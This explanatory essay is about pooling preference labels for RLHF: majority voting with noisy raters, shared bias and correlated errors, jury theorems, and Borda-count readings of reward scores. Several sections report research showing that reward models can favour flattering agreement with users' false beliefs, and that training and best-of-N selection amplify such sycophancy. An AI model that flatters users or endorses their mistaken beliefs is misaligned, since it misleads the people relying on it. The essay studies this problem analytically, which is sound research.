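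The rest of the proof compares each situation with its mirror image. The omniscient aggregator earns the same in both, and so does majority voting. If no rule has a higher average over the pair than majority voting, any rule that does better in one must do worse in the other. So any other rule has at least as much regret as majority voting's greatest regret, either in the situation where that occurs or in its mirror image, and no rule has a smaller worst-case regret.

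Majority voting has the highest average over a pair if selling is still the better bet when the number of buyers falls just short of a majority. Let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the probabilities that an expert buys when the stock is going to rise and when it is going to fall, and let $m=\lfloor (n-1)/2\rfloor$. The threshold $g(n)$ is the largest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{(q_1(1-q_1))^m(1-2q_1)}{\psi_\lambda(1)-q_1}\le\frac{(q_0(1-q_0))^m(1-2q_0)}{\psi_\lambda(1)-q_0}\cdot\frac{2\lambda+\ln\frac{1-q_0}{q_0}}{2\lambda-\ln\frac{1-q_0}{q_0}}$$

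holds for all $q_0\le q_1$ between $\psi_\lambda(0)$ and one half.

For one or two experts, the inequality always holds, so $g(n)$ is infinite. Huang and colleagues plot $g(n)$ from three to 20 experts, and it falls in steps over this range. Its value is the same for three and four experts, for five and six, and so on, because adding one expert to an odd-sized group does not change how well majority voting performs. Breaking a tie with a coin toss is equivalent to ignoring one expert at random.

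The formula gives a threshold of about 2.6 for three experts and 1.7 for five. At $\lambda=2.6$, an expert who puts the chance of a rise at 60 per cent buys 74 per cent of the time, and at $\lambda=1.7$ she buys 66 per cent of the time. The theorem covers the noisy experts in the stock example, who have $\lambda=2.5$, in a group of three but not in a group of five. The formula also implies that $g(n)$ approaches zero as the group grows, because for any fixed $\lambda$ above zero the powers of $m$ eventually break the inequality. The theorem therefore covers very large groups only if their members choose almost at random.

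Huang and colleagues computed worst-case regret for one, three and five experts with $\lambda$ up to 5, and found that majority voting sometimes remained optimal beyond the threshold $g(n)$. With five experts and a high enough $\lambda$, however, a more complicated rule had lower regret.

### When noise improves a group

The other half of the theorem generalises the stock example. Perfect rationality is always best for a single expert. But for any group of two or more, there is at least one set of signals and one finite $\lambda$ for which the best rule earns more with noisy experts than any rule could with rational ones. With three or more experts, majority voting is enough to gain this advantage. In the example, a rational expert sells whichever signal she sees, so her choice doesn't reveal the signal. A noisy expert's choice partly reveals it, much as a rater's mistakes reveal the size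 of a utility gap in the logit model.

This is a claim that such cases exist, and cases where noise does harm are easy to find. Suppose that stocks rise and fall equally often and that each expert's signal is right 70 per cent of the time. Rational experts follow their signals, so a majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time. With $\lambda=2.5$, each expert is right only 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of three is right 72 per cent of the time. Noise lowers accuracy here because a rational expert's advice already reveals her signal, and noise makes that signal harder to infer.

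Huang and colleagues also find that, for three and five experts, worst-case regret falls and then rises as $\lambda$ increases, and they infer that moderate noise can help. But the benchmark also changes with $\lambda$, because the omniscient aggregator receives the same noisy reports. Regret may therefore fall only because the benchmark gets worse.

### Experiments with a language model

Huang and colleagues tested their ideas on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024. A language model chooses each token (a piece of text) with probability proportional to $e^{z/t}$, where $z$ is the model's internal score for that token and $t$ is the temperature setting. This has the same form as quantal response. If the scores are proportional to expected utility, as they assume, $1/t$ corresponds to $\lambda$.

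They first gave the model a standard puzzle about belief. Two boxes hold known numbers of red and blue balls, and each box has a known chance of being chosen. Someone draws a ball of a stated colour, and the model has to say which box it came from. They varied the numbers in steps of one fifth to produce 400 scenarios, and put each to the model 20 times at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. They then fitted a logistic curve to predict the share of answers naming the left box from the correct probability of that box. At temperature 0, the correct probability perfectly separated left answers from right ones, so the fitted $\lambda$ was infinite. It was 13.25 at temperature 0.5 and 8.93 at temperature 1.

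These estimates are imprecise. The fitted slopes, which are twice $\lambda$, were 26.49 with a standard error of 10.23 and 17.86 with a standard error of 5.44. If $\lambda$ were proportional to $1/t$, halving the temperature would double $\lambda$, but the estimate rose by only about half. The model also wrote out its calculations before answering, so temperature affected its reasoning as well as its final choice.

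Both values are also well above the thresholds of 2.6 for three experts and 1.7 for five. At $\lambda=8.93$, an expert who thinks one box is 60 per cent likely names it 97 per cent of the time. The theorem therefore does not establish that majority voting is the optimal robust rule for this model at either temperature. The experiments are mainly evidence about whether noise can improve a group's decisions.

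For that question, the authors also used 500 problems from MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths questions with five options each. They collected 20 answers to each problem at each temperature, repeatedly drew one, three or five at random, and took the most popular option. In both studies, a single answer was slightly better at temperature 0, but groups of three and five did better at higher temperatures.

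One of the problems is to find the ratio in which to mix two alloys to get equal amounts of copper and zinc. The model correctly calculated 2:1, which was not among the options, while the answer key gave 1:2. At temperature 0, 19 of the 20 answers were 2:2, so the vote was always wrong. At temperature 1, four answers were 1:2 and 16 were 2:2. Huang and colleagues present this as a case where randomness sometimes lets the group find the right answer. But voting makes a match with the key less likely. One answer drawn from those 20 matches it 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a majority of three and 3 per cent for a majority of five.

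The same thing happens whenever the model's most common answer is wrong. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one, the chance that a vote over independent samples picks the right one approaches zero as the number of samples grows. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) bounds how fast a vote settles on the most common answer. For the alloy problem, with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, the bound implies that a vote over 20 samples would choose 2:2 at least 97 per cent of the time. Voting can raise accuracy on MathQA only on problems where the right answer is the most common one but the model sometimes misses it.

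Other researchers have found much less benefit from resampling one model. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that had to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. When they sampled the same model repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, it made errors on almost exactly the same items, and a majority vote of three barely reduced the loss. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) likewise reports, from a mathematics competition, that a model with a fixed prompt repeats its systematic mistakes whatever the random seed. The gains on MathQA may be larger because long calculations can go wrong in many ways, while a yes-or-no judgement can be wrong in only one.

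### What carries over to preference labels

For preference labels, the state would be which of two responses is better, and the signals would be whatever each rater notices about them. The theorem then gives the counting rule with the smallest worst-case regret, but that rule may still be a poor guide to which response is better. When $\lambda=0$, raters choose at random and their labels contain no information. Majority voting is still the optimal robust rule, because no other rule has a better worst case, but it is right only half the time. Its regret can be as high as 1, because the omniscient aggregator may know from the prior alone which response is better.

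The stock example has a direct counterpart in preference labelling. Suppose that raters compare a detailed response with a brief one, and that in a quarter of such pairs the detailed response contains an error that makes it worse. Half the raters can confirm that the detailed response is correct when it is, and none can when it is wrong. A rater who cannot confirm it puts the chance that the brief response is better at 40 per cent. With $\lambda=2.5$, 86 per cent of raters choose the detailed response when it is correct, and 73 per cent still choose it when it is wrong. The majority always favours the detailed response, so it is right in three pairs out of four, however many raters vote.

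Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these labels gives the same result. When the detailed response is wrong, its 73 per cent share of the labels translates into a scaled gap of 1.0 in its favour, and more labels only make that estimate more precise. The gap equals $\lambda$ times the difference in expected utility for a rater who could not confirm the response. Pooling has recovered what the raters expected given their evidence, even though the response they expected to be better is actually worse.

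A developer could do better by looking at the size of the majority. Since 86 per cent of raters choose a detailed response when it is correct and 73 per cent when it is wrong, a majority below about 80 per cent suggests an error. But to learn these rates she needs pairs for which she already knows the better response. Li and Hai had items with known answers, and used half of them to choose how many approving votes a committee of models should require, allowing for the relative harm of accepting a bad item and rejecting a good one. On the other half, majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 (lower is better). Choosing the number of votes as if the models erred independently reduced the loss to 52.50, which was most of the improvement, and also accounting for correlated errors reduced it to 50.77.

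The theorem also concerns several votes on the same question, so it does not apply to training a reward model on single votes about many different pairs. For a single vote, Huang and colleagues show that noise can only reduce accuracy.

Their central assumption, that signals are independent and identically distributed given the state, is also hard to meet, partly because raters of one pair all read the same two responses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real experts may be correlated, and that their model gives everyone the same $\lambda$. The case for majority voting depends heavily on independence. Suppose that three raters are each right 60 per cent of the time, and that whenever anyone errs, exactly two of them do. The majority is then wrong 60 per cent of the time, while a developer who follows one rater chosen at random is wrong only 40 per cent of the time.

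Economists have studied what to do when such correlations are possible but unknown. *A Random Dictator Is All You Need* (2023) considers equally reliable voters whose errors an opponent may correlate in the most damaging way. With many voters, following one chosen at random is optimal, whether the decision-maker wants to minimise worst-case regret or maximise the guaranteed payoff. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, allow sources of differing quality. In their example, a health agency must decide whether to treat patients who have either Covid or flu. It knows how common coughs and fevers are with each disease, but not how often the two symptoms occur together. It gets the best guaranteed payoff by looking only at the cough, the more useful symptom for that decision. They prove that using only the best source gives the best guarantee for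 any choice between two actions when there are two possible states. A developer who knew how reliable each rater was, but nothing about how their errors were related, would therefore get the best guarantee by using only the best rater's labels.

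## The objection that raters share biases

Raters can judge every pair independently and still make the same mistake. If most people like replies that flatter the user, for example, most raters may score a flattering reply a little too highly. Hiring more raters then adds more labels with the same mistake, and the developer grows more confident in the wrong answer.

### What pooled labels converge on

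We can write the objection down by splitting what a rater perceives into three parts. Rater $a$ perceives the utility of response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$v_a(x,y)=u(x,y)+b(x,y)+\frac{\varepsilon_a(x,y)}{\lambda}.$$

Here $u$ is utility according to the underlying preference, $b$ is the shared bias, and $\varepsilon_a$ is the rater's private noise. The bias has no subscript for the rater because everyone has it. If the noise is Gumbel and independent, the derivation of the logit form goes through as before with $u+b$ in place of $u$. As labels accumulate, the share of raters who choose the first response therefore converges to

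$$\sigma\big(\lambda\,[(u_1-u_2)+(b_1-b_2)]\big).$$

Averaging removes the raters' private noise but leaves their shared bias, so the fitted reward gap between two responses converges on the true gap plus the difference in shared bias.

If a correct response is truly better than a flattering one by 0.3, after multiplication by $\lambda$, 57 per cent of unbiased raters would choose it. If the raters share a bias of 0.7 towards flattery on the same scale, the flattering response leads by 0.4 in perceived utility and gets 60 per cent of the labels. A single rater is then right 40 per cent of the time, and adding raters makes the majority less reliable. The majority is right about 25 per cent of the time with 11 raters and only about 2 per cent with 101, as Condorcet's jury theorem implies when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. With 1,000 labels split 600 to 400, the developer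 would seem to have firm evidence for the worse response.

She could not discover the mistake from the labels. She would see a 60 per cent share if raters leaned by 0.7 towards the flattering response against a true gap of 0.3, but also if they had no lean and the flattering response really were better by 0.4. Labels identify only the sum of the lean and the true gap. Checking whether two raters' labels on the same pair are independent would not help either, because they are independent given the pair throughout this example. The example violates the assumption that errors have the same distribution whatever the features of a response.

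The lean need not be equally strong in everyone. If half the raters leaned towards flattery by 1.4 and the other half not at all, 59 per cent would still choose the flattering response. But if half leaned towards flattery by 0.7 and half leaned against it by 0.7, the correct response would get 57 per cent of the labels, almost the same share as from unbiased raters. Individual biases that point in different directions roughly cancel, as defenders of pooling expect, and the objection applies to the bias that remains.

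Collecting a single label on each of many different pairs does not protect against this shared bias, because a reward model that can detect flattery will learn to add 0.7 to the score of a flattering response on every prompt.

### Correlated noise is a different problem

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, distinguish shared bias from correlated errors, which people often treat as the same thing. They suggest that raters working under strain, for instance after reading a run of distressing conversations, may come to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the labels come from raters in this state, and that the state raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by $\delta$. The comforting response's overall share then rises by $f\delta$. If a fifth of the labels come from strained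 raters and strain adds 15 percentage points, that share rises by 3 points, whether or not the raters' labels are independent.

Correlation affects something else, which is how precisely a given number of labels measures the share. Raters who work for the same vendor may have the same schedule, the same supervisor and the same recent assignments. On any given pair, their labels may then agree with each other more than with the labels of raters elsewhere, in one direction on one occasion and the other direction on the next. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two labels from the same cluster and $n$ the size of a cluster. The variance of a cluster's average is

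$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big],$$

because each label contributes its own variance and a covariance with each of the $n-1$ others. A workforce of $N$ raters is therefore as informative as

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of raters. With 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and $\rho=0.1$, the denominator is 20.9 and the effective number is about 48. A 60 per cent share from 1,000 independent raters gives a standard error of 0.065 for the utility gap. From 48 it gives 0.30, and the 95 per cent confidence interval stretches from −0.17 to 0.98, so the labels no longer establish even which response the raters prefer.

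The size of the clusters matters as much as the correlation. If the same 1,000 raters came in clusters of 10, they would count as 526 independent raters. If the developer kept her five clusters and hired more raters within them, the effective number could never exceed $5/0.1=50$, so she would do better to sign up more vendors.

These figures are illustrations. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say, nobody has directly measured the correlation within clusters of preference raters, and the evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people review violent and abusive material. The arithmetic still shows why the effective number of raters is a poor guide to whether labels are right. If a thousand independent raters all lean towards flattery, their effective number is still a thousand, and they give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The effective number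 describes how closely the sample matches what a very large pool of such raters would say.

However, correlation between labels can hide a bias. Suppose the developer knows from an outside source that the true share is 50 per cent, but strain has moved the share in her labels to 53. If she has 1,000 independent labels, the standard error is 1.6 points, which gives her a fair chance of noticing the shift. If correlation reduces the effective number of labels to 48, the standard error rises to 7.2 points and she has almost no chance of noticing it.

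Whether an error counts as noise or bias also depends on where the labels come from. Suppose one vendor's trainer tells raters to prefer bulleted lists. If the developer uses 50 vendors whose trainers have different quirks, the error is correlated noise, and adding vendors will average it out. If she uses only that vendor, every label has the same bias, and collecting more labels won't remove it.

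### Juries whose votes are correlated

Condorcet's theorem tolerates some correlation. Krishna Ladha proved a version for dependent votes in 1992, which Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate. Let $d$ be the number of correct votes that we expect beyond half, and $V$ the variance of the number of correct votes, which includes the covariances between voters. Then

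$$\Pr(\text{majority right})\ \ge\ \frac{d^2}{V+d^2}.$$

The majority errs only if the number of correct votes falls at least $d$ below its average, and this is unlikely when the spread is small compared with $d$. If every voter is right with probability $p$ and every two voters have correlation $\rho$, the guarantee for a very large jury approaches

$$\frac{(p-\tfrac12)^2}{(p-\tfrac12)^2+\rho\,p(1-p)}.$$

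With $p=0.6$, this is 100 per cent when $\rho=0$, 81 per cent when $\rho=0.01$, and only 29 per cent when $\rho=0.1$.

A jury can do well even when its guarantee is low, because the bound uses only pairwise correlations and must hold for the worst arrangement consistent with them. Positive correlations weaken the guarantee and negative ones strengthen it. Arrhenius and Markström give an extreme case in which just over half the voters are right every time, say exactly 51 in a jury of 101, but which voters are right changes. The correlations are slightly negative, because when one voter is right, fewer of the others can be. Each voter is barely better than a coin flip, but the number of correct votes never varies, so $V$ is zero and the majority is certain to be right.

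Another common model of dependence has an opinion leader whose judgement each voter copies with some probability. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates this model into covariances and correlation coefficients so that results from one approach can be used in the other. In the simplest case, the leader is right as often as everyone else, and two voters who each copy her with probability $q$ have a correlation of $q^2$. If everyone is right 60 per cent of the time when judging alone and voters copy the leader one time in ten, 64 per cent of a large group will be right when she is right and 54 per cent when she is wrong, so the majority is right either way. If they copy her three times in ten, the figures are 72 and 42 per cent. The majority then always sides with the leader and is right only 60 per cent of the time, however many people vote, even though the correlation between two voters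 is just 0.09. Raters may have no leader, but a misleading worked example in their instructions would have the same effect.

Correlated errors also make unanimity weaker evidence that a label is correct. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a simulation of 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they erred independently, all 14 would be wrong together about once in 20 million questions. The simulation then correlated their errors by drawing each adviser's performance partly from a common source. With a correlation of 0.2 between the underlying draws, all 14 were wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 67. A developer who keeps only the pairs on which every rater agrees, to get clean labels, will therefore keep many more errors than they would if raters erred independently.

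### Raters who read the same two responses

In most models with correlated votes, a large enough majority can still approach certainty if the correlations are weak. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Condorcet's theorem assumes that votes are independent given the truth, which would make sense if each juror had gathered her own evidence. But jurors all hear the same witnesses, and the shared evidence can mislead them all, for example if the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the scene. If we knew that the defendant was guilty and saw ten jurors vote to acquit, we would infer that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit as well. So the votes are not independent given the truth, though they may be independent given the evidence.

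Dietrich and List define a juror's competence as her chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, and assume it is always above one half. They prove that as the jury grows, the chance that the majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches one. But the ideal observer is wrong whenever the evidence is misleading, so the chance of a correct verdict converges to the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose that evidence misleads in one case in ten and that each juror reads it as the ideal observer would 80 per cent of the time. A single juror is then right 74 per cent of the time, and larger juries approach 90 per cent but cannot exceed it.

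This limit applies even when the vote is unanimous. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and ten jurors all vote to convict, the chance that the defendant is guilty is 90 per cent. With ten independent jurors who were each right 74 per cent of the time, it would be 99.997 per cent.

Raters are in the same position as these jurors. They all read the same prompt and the same two responses, and unless they look things up, they have no other evidence beyond general knowledge. If a response convincingly cites a study that does not exist, the hundredth rater is no more likely to notice than the first. The limit applies even to unbiased raters who weigh the evidence as well as anyone could. A shared bias lowers the limit further, since biased raters may misread evidence that an ideal observer would read correctly.

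Dietrich and Spiekermann extend the argument from evidence to anything that influences several votes at once. Voters may share a language, a method or a hypothesis, and even a hot room can impair everyone's judgement. Secret ballots stop voters from influencing each other but don't remove these shared influences. The demand that opinions be "independent" is therefore ambiguous. In an earlier paper, *Independent opinions?* (2013), they distinguish four notions of independence and argue that the right one depends on how people formed their opinions, including what evidence they all saw.

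The ambiguity matters because a jury theorem needs voters to be both independent and competent with the same facts held fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that this is hard to achieve. If we hold fixed only which response is better, raters are plausibly right more than half the time, since most pairs are not misleading, but their labels are not independent. If we hold the pair itself fixed, independence is plausible, but raters must then be right more than half the time on every pair, including the ones with the convincing fake citation. It is easy to defend pooling by assuming independence with the pair held fixed, but competence with only the better response held fixed. The ordinary logit model makes the more demanding assumption about both independence and competence.

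### Why a large majority can do worse than one rater

Suppose that raters are right 90 per cent of the time on half the pairs and 40 per cent of the time on the rest, and that their labels are independent given the pair. The lean towards flattery from the earlier example could alone produce these rates. On half the pairs, the better response is also the flattering one and has a true lead of 1.5. The lean raises this lead to 2.2, so 90 per cent of raters choose the better response. On the other half, the better response is the plain one and has a true lead of 0.3. The lean turns this lead into a deficit of 0.4, so 40 per cent choose the better response.

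| Number of raters | Majority right on the first half | Majority right on the second half | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| 3 | 97% | 35% | 66% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 25% | 62% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 2% | 51% |

A majority vote of three raters is slightly more accurate than a single rater, but each further increase in the number of raters lowers accuracy. Larger majorities can improve only a little on pairs where raters are already right 90 per cent of the time, and they do much worse on the others. In the limit, the majority is right only on the half of the pairs where most raters are right.

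Although the labels are independent given the pair, the raters' errors are correlated across pairs. If one rater is wrong, the pair probably belongs to the harder half, so the next rater is more likely to be wrong too. The covariance between two raters' errors is the variance of the accuracy rate across pairs, $0.25^2=0.0625$. The variance of a single rater's errors is $0.65\times0.35=0.2275$, so the error correlation is about 0.27. A shared lean can therefore show up as correlated errors in a dataset where several raters have labelled each pair and the right answers are known.

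Whether pooling helps, however, depends on the proportion of pairs on which most raters are wrong, and two datasets with the same average accuracy and error correlation can differ widely in that proportion. If raters are right 77.5 per cent of the time on four-fifths of the pairs and 15 per cent of the time on the rest, one rater is again right 65 per cent of the time overall and the error correlation is again 0.27, but the majority vote of a large group of raters is now right on 80 per cent of the pairs.

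Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem shows that when competence varies from problem to problem, larger groups do better, up to a ceiling, provided that competence tends to exceed one half. An accuracy of 60 per cent must be at least as common as one of 40, 90 at least as common as 10, and so on. The ceiling is the share of problems on which most people are right, plus half the share on which people are right exactly half the time. The example in the table breaks the condition on competence, because some pairs have an accuracy of 40 per cent and none have 60. If half of the harder pairs had an accuracy of 60 per cent instead, the condition would hold, and one rater would be right 70 per cent of the time and a large majority 75 per cent.

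### How training amplifies a lean

The damage does not stop at the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk follow their 3-point shift through the later stages of training. If a response's share rises from 50 to 53 per cent, its fitted score relative to the other response rises by $\log(0.53/0.47)$, or about 0.12. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores while penalising it for drifting too far from where it began. The ideal result of that procedure is

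$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives the original model's probabilities and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards reward. A score advantage of 0.12 multiplies a response's odds by $e^{0.12\beta}$. With $\beta=10$, a tilt that moved three labels in a hundred more than triples the odds. The correct and flattering responses diverge further. If the original model gave each of them half the time and $\beta=5$, training on the biased labels would produce the flattering one 88 per cent of the time. Training on unbiased labels would produce it 18 per cent of the time.

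Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for the tendency of language models to go along with a user's mistaken belief. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if the response endorses the false belief in the prompt and 0 if it does not. For the ideal trained model, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[A]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\big(A,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}.$$

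The left side is the increase in sycophancy, and the denominator on the right is always positive. So training makes the model more sycophantic exactly when agreement correlates positively with $e^{\beta r}$ among the responses the original model would give. When training optimizes only weakly for the score, sycophancy rises if agreeing responses have a higher mean score than correcting ones.

The increase also depends on how often the model agreed at the start. A model that initially agrees half the time produces plenty of both kinds of response for training to reweight. If it initially agreed 1 per cent of the time, the same pressure that raised the flattering response from 50 to 88 per cent would raise agreement only to 7 per cent.

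Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing $N$ responses from the language model and keeping the one with the highest score. Under this best-of-$N$ method, a response that scores at least as well as a fraction $U$ of the language model's responses becomes $N\,U^{N-1}$ times as likely as before. With 16 draws, a response at the 90th percentile becomes about three times as likely, and a median response is almost never selected. Shapira and colleagues prove that sycophancy rises if agreement is positively correlated with $U^{N-1}$, a condition similar to the one for training.

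### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Both conditions concern the reward model's scores, and the scores come from raters. To connect the two, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects him. Comparisons between two agreeing responses cannot reveal whether raters favour agreement. Their bias statistic averages the log-odds of choosing the agreeing response over all mixed pairs for a prompt:

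$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\!\left[\log\frac{\Pr(y_1\text{ beats }y_0\mid x)}{\Pr(y_0\text{ beats }y_1\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_1$ is an agreeing response and $y_0$ a correcting one. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and labels are unlimited, $B(x)$ is equal to the difference between the mean scores of the two groups. Training with weak pressure therefore raises sycophancy on a prompt if and only if $B(x)$ is positive.

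In the decomposition, $B(x)$ is the average lean towards agreement minus the average amount by which corrections are truly better, both multiplied by $\lambda$. If these two terms are 0.7 and 0.3, $B(x)$ is 0.4. If the second is 1.5 instead, $B(x)$ is −0.8, and training makes the model less sycophantic, though not by as much as it would with unbiased raters. So $B(x)$ can be negative even when raters are considerably biased.

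$B(x)$ can be positive even if raters favour neither side of any public debate. They may prefer responses that agree with the user, whether the user says that a policy works or that it fails. A reward model trained on equal numbers of prompts from each side would still learn to score agreement highly.

Raters' choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four responses, two agreeing and two correcting, in which preferences form a cycle. Most raters prefer the third to the second, the second to the fourth and the fourth to the third. Here the bias statistic $B(x)$ is 0.32, but the fitted scores favour correction by 0.07. They also prove that such reversals require a poor fit. If all the true and fitted choice probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and the fitted ones are off by 2 percentage points on average, the fitted scores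 must favour agreement by at least $B(x)-0.22$. A bias statistic of 0.4 therefore still guarantees that they favour agreement.

### Tilts measured in reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a false belief. They added pressure from the user to factual questions. In one version, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says he thinks so but isn't sure. In another, the model has already answered, and the user says the answer doesn't seem right and asks if the model is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models then scored the responses. All three were trained on human comparisons, and they had between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters.

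The agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers then checked whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-$N$ to a different language model that had not yet been through reward training. As $N$ grew, the chosen response was sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less often on the others. After reward training, the same language model was more sycophantic overall than before.

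This supports the second half of the objection, that optimisation amplifies whatever tilt the reward model has. It is weaker evidence for the first half, because the experiments measured the tilts of reward models, not raters. A reward model with 0.4 billion parameters may not have learned that muscle cannot turn into fat, and could then score the agreeing response higher even if every rater knew it was wrong. The instructions also produced different styles, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have scored the agreeing responses higher more for their encouraging tone than for the agreement itself. They also acknowledge that they did not control for length. Their evidence about people comes from Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match a user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

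There are at least two explanations for such a preference. Raters may like a response that is supportive or saves the user's face, even if they know the user is wrong. Or they may share the user's misconception and choose the response they believe is true. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the effect of shared misconceptions is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, as when a company asks its users to choose between two replies. If so, labels from separate raters should yield less sycophantic models, but Shapira and colleagues did not test this. The two explanations also call for different remedies, since using knowledgeable raters would address shared misconceptions, but those raters might like supportive or face-saving responses as much as anyone else.

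### The reply that quality outweighs small leans

Defenders of pooling can accept the decomposition but argue that the lean does little harm. It reverses the raters' preference only when it opposes the true gap and is larger than it. With a lean of 0.7, raters still favour the better response whenever it leads by more than 0.7, and the lean strengthens that preference when the better response is also the more flattering one. The experiments offer some support for this argument, since the reward models still scored correction higher on 60 to 70 per cent of prompts designed to make them favour agreement.

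If the shared bias $b$ is bounded, so is the utility a developer can lose by always picking the response with the highest biased score, $u+b$. Suppose that $b$ never differs by more than 0.7 between any two responses to a prompt. The developer may pick the wrong response every time, but its true utility will be at most 0.7 below that of the best response, because its $u+b$ is at least as high.

Shapira and colleagues also point out that raters can prefer agreement in most mixed pairs and still produce a reward model that gives correction the higher mean score, which seems to help the defenders. Suppose nine agreeing responses in ten beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54 per cent of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds of agreement winning are −0.09, because the absurd response loses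 so heavily that it outweighs the narrow wins of the other nine.

This offers little comfort, because the mean score decides the outcome only when training is very weak. Suppose that the original model agrees half the time and that every correction has a score of zero. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.1, training favours agreement. It nearly eliminates the absurd responses and makes the plausible ones more common, so sycophancy rises to 57 per cent at $\beta=1$ and 87 per cent at $\beta=5$. Shapira and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which agreement has the higher mean score but strong training favours correction because a few corrections score extremely well. Small biases that are harmless on average can therefore still decide the outcome through their effect on the high-scoring responses that training selects.

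The bound on the lost quality has a similar weakness. It depends on the largest bias among all the responses that training might reach, which may be far larger than any among the responses that raters compared. Suppose that each response the raters compared contained at most one compliment, and that the reward model learned to add 0.7 for it. If the model adds the same amount for each further compliment, a response with five gets a bonus of 3.5 and can outscore one that is truly better by 3. The raters never saw such a response, and might well have found it cloying.

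## The objection that there may be no single preference to recover

Pooling labels faces a deeper problem than shared bias if raters want different things, or if some of them have no preference between the two responses, because there may then be no single preference to recover. Developers can still fit the Bradley-Terry model and get a score for every response, but it is unclear what the score measures.

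### Scores as the result of a vote

Suppose that 51 raters rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and 49 rank them as B, C, A. No rater is unsure or makes a mistake. If every rater compares every pair, the responses get the following numbers of wins.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51 | 51 | 102 |
| B | 49 | – | 100 | 149 |
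| C | 49 | 0 | – | 49 |

A beats each rival by 51 to 49, but B has the most wins overall because every rater prefers B to C. With A's score set to zero, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores are 0.71 for B and −0.80 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first and predicts that 67 per cent of raters will prefer it to A, when only 49 per cent do.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard fit always ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the others. Let $p_{ab}$ be the share who choose $a$ over $b$, and suppose that raters compare all pairs equally often. The likelihood peaks where its slope with respect to each score $r_a$ is zero:

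$$\sum_{b\neq a}\big[p_{ab}-\sigma(r_a-r_b)\big]=0.$$

The fitted scores must therefore predict each response's total wins correctly, even if they mispredict individual comparisons. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores rank responses by Borda count. This ranking is also the order of utility if all raters share one preference and choose with logit noise, but if their preferences differ, it is the result of a Borda vote among them.

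B may well be the better choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 49 raters rank A last. But choosing between B and the majority's favourite requires a judgement about fairness, and collecting more labels would not settle it.

The result also depends on which responses are in the dataset. If raters only compared A with B, A would rank above B. If A and B are equally common in the dataset, B ranks above A once C makes up more than 2 per cent of the responses. An estimate of one underlying preference would not change in this way, because in the logit model a third response does not affect the gap between the other two. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, stress that unlimited data does not remove this dependence.

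Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can gain by lying. If the 51 raters who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, A would come first with 102 wins, ahead of C with 100 and B with 98. Hired raters who see a few pairs each have little reason or opportunity to do this, but an organised group of users might have both.

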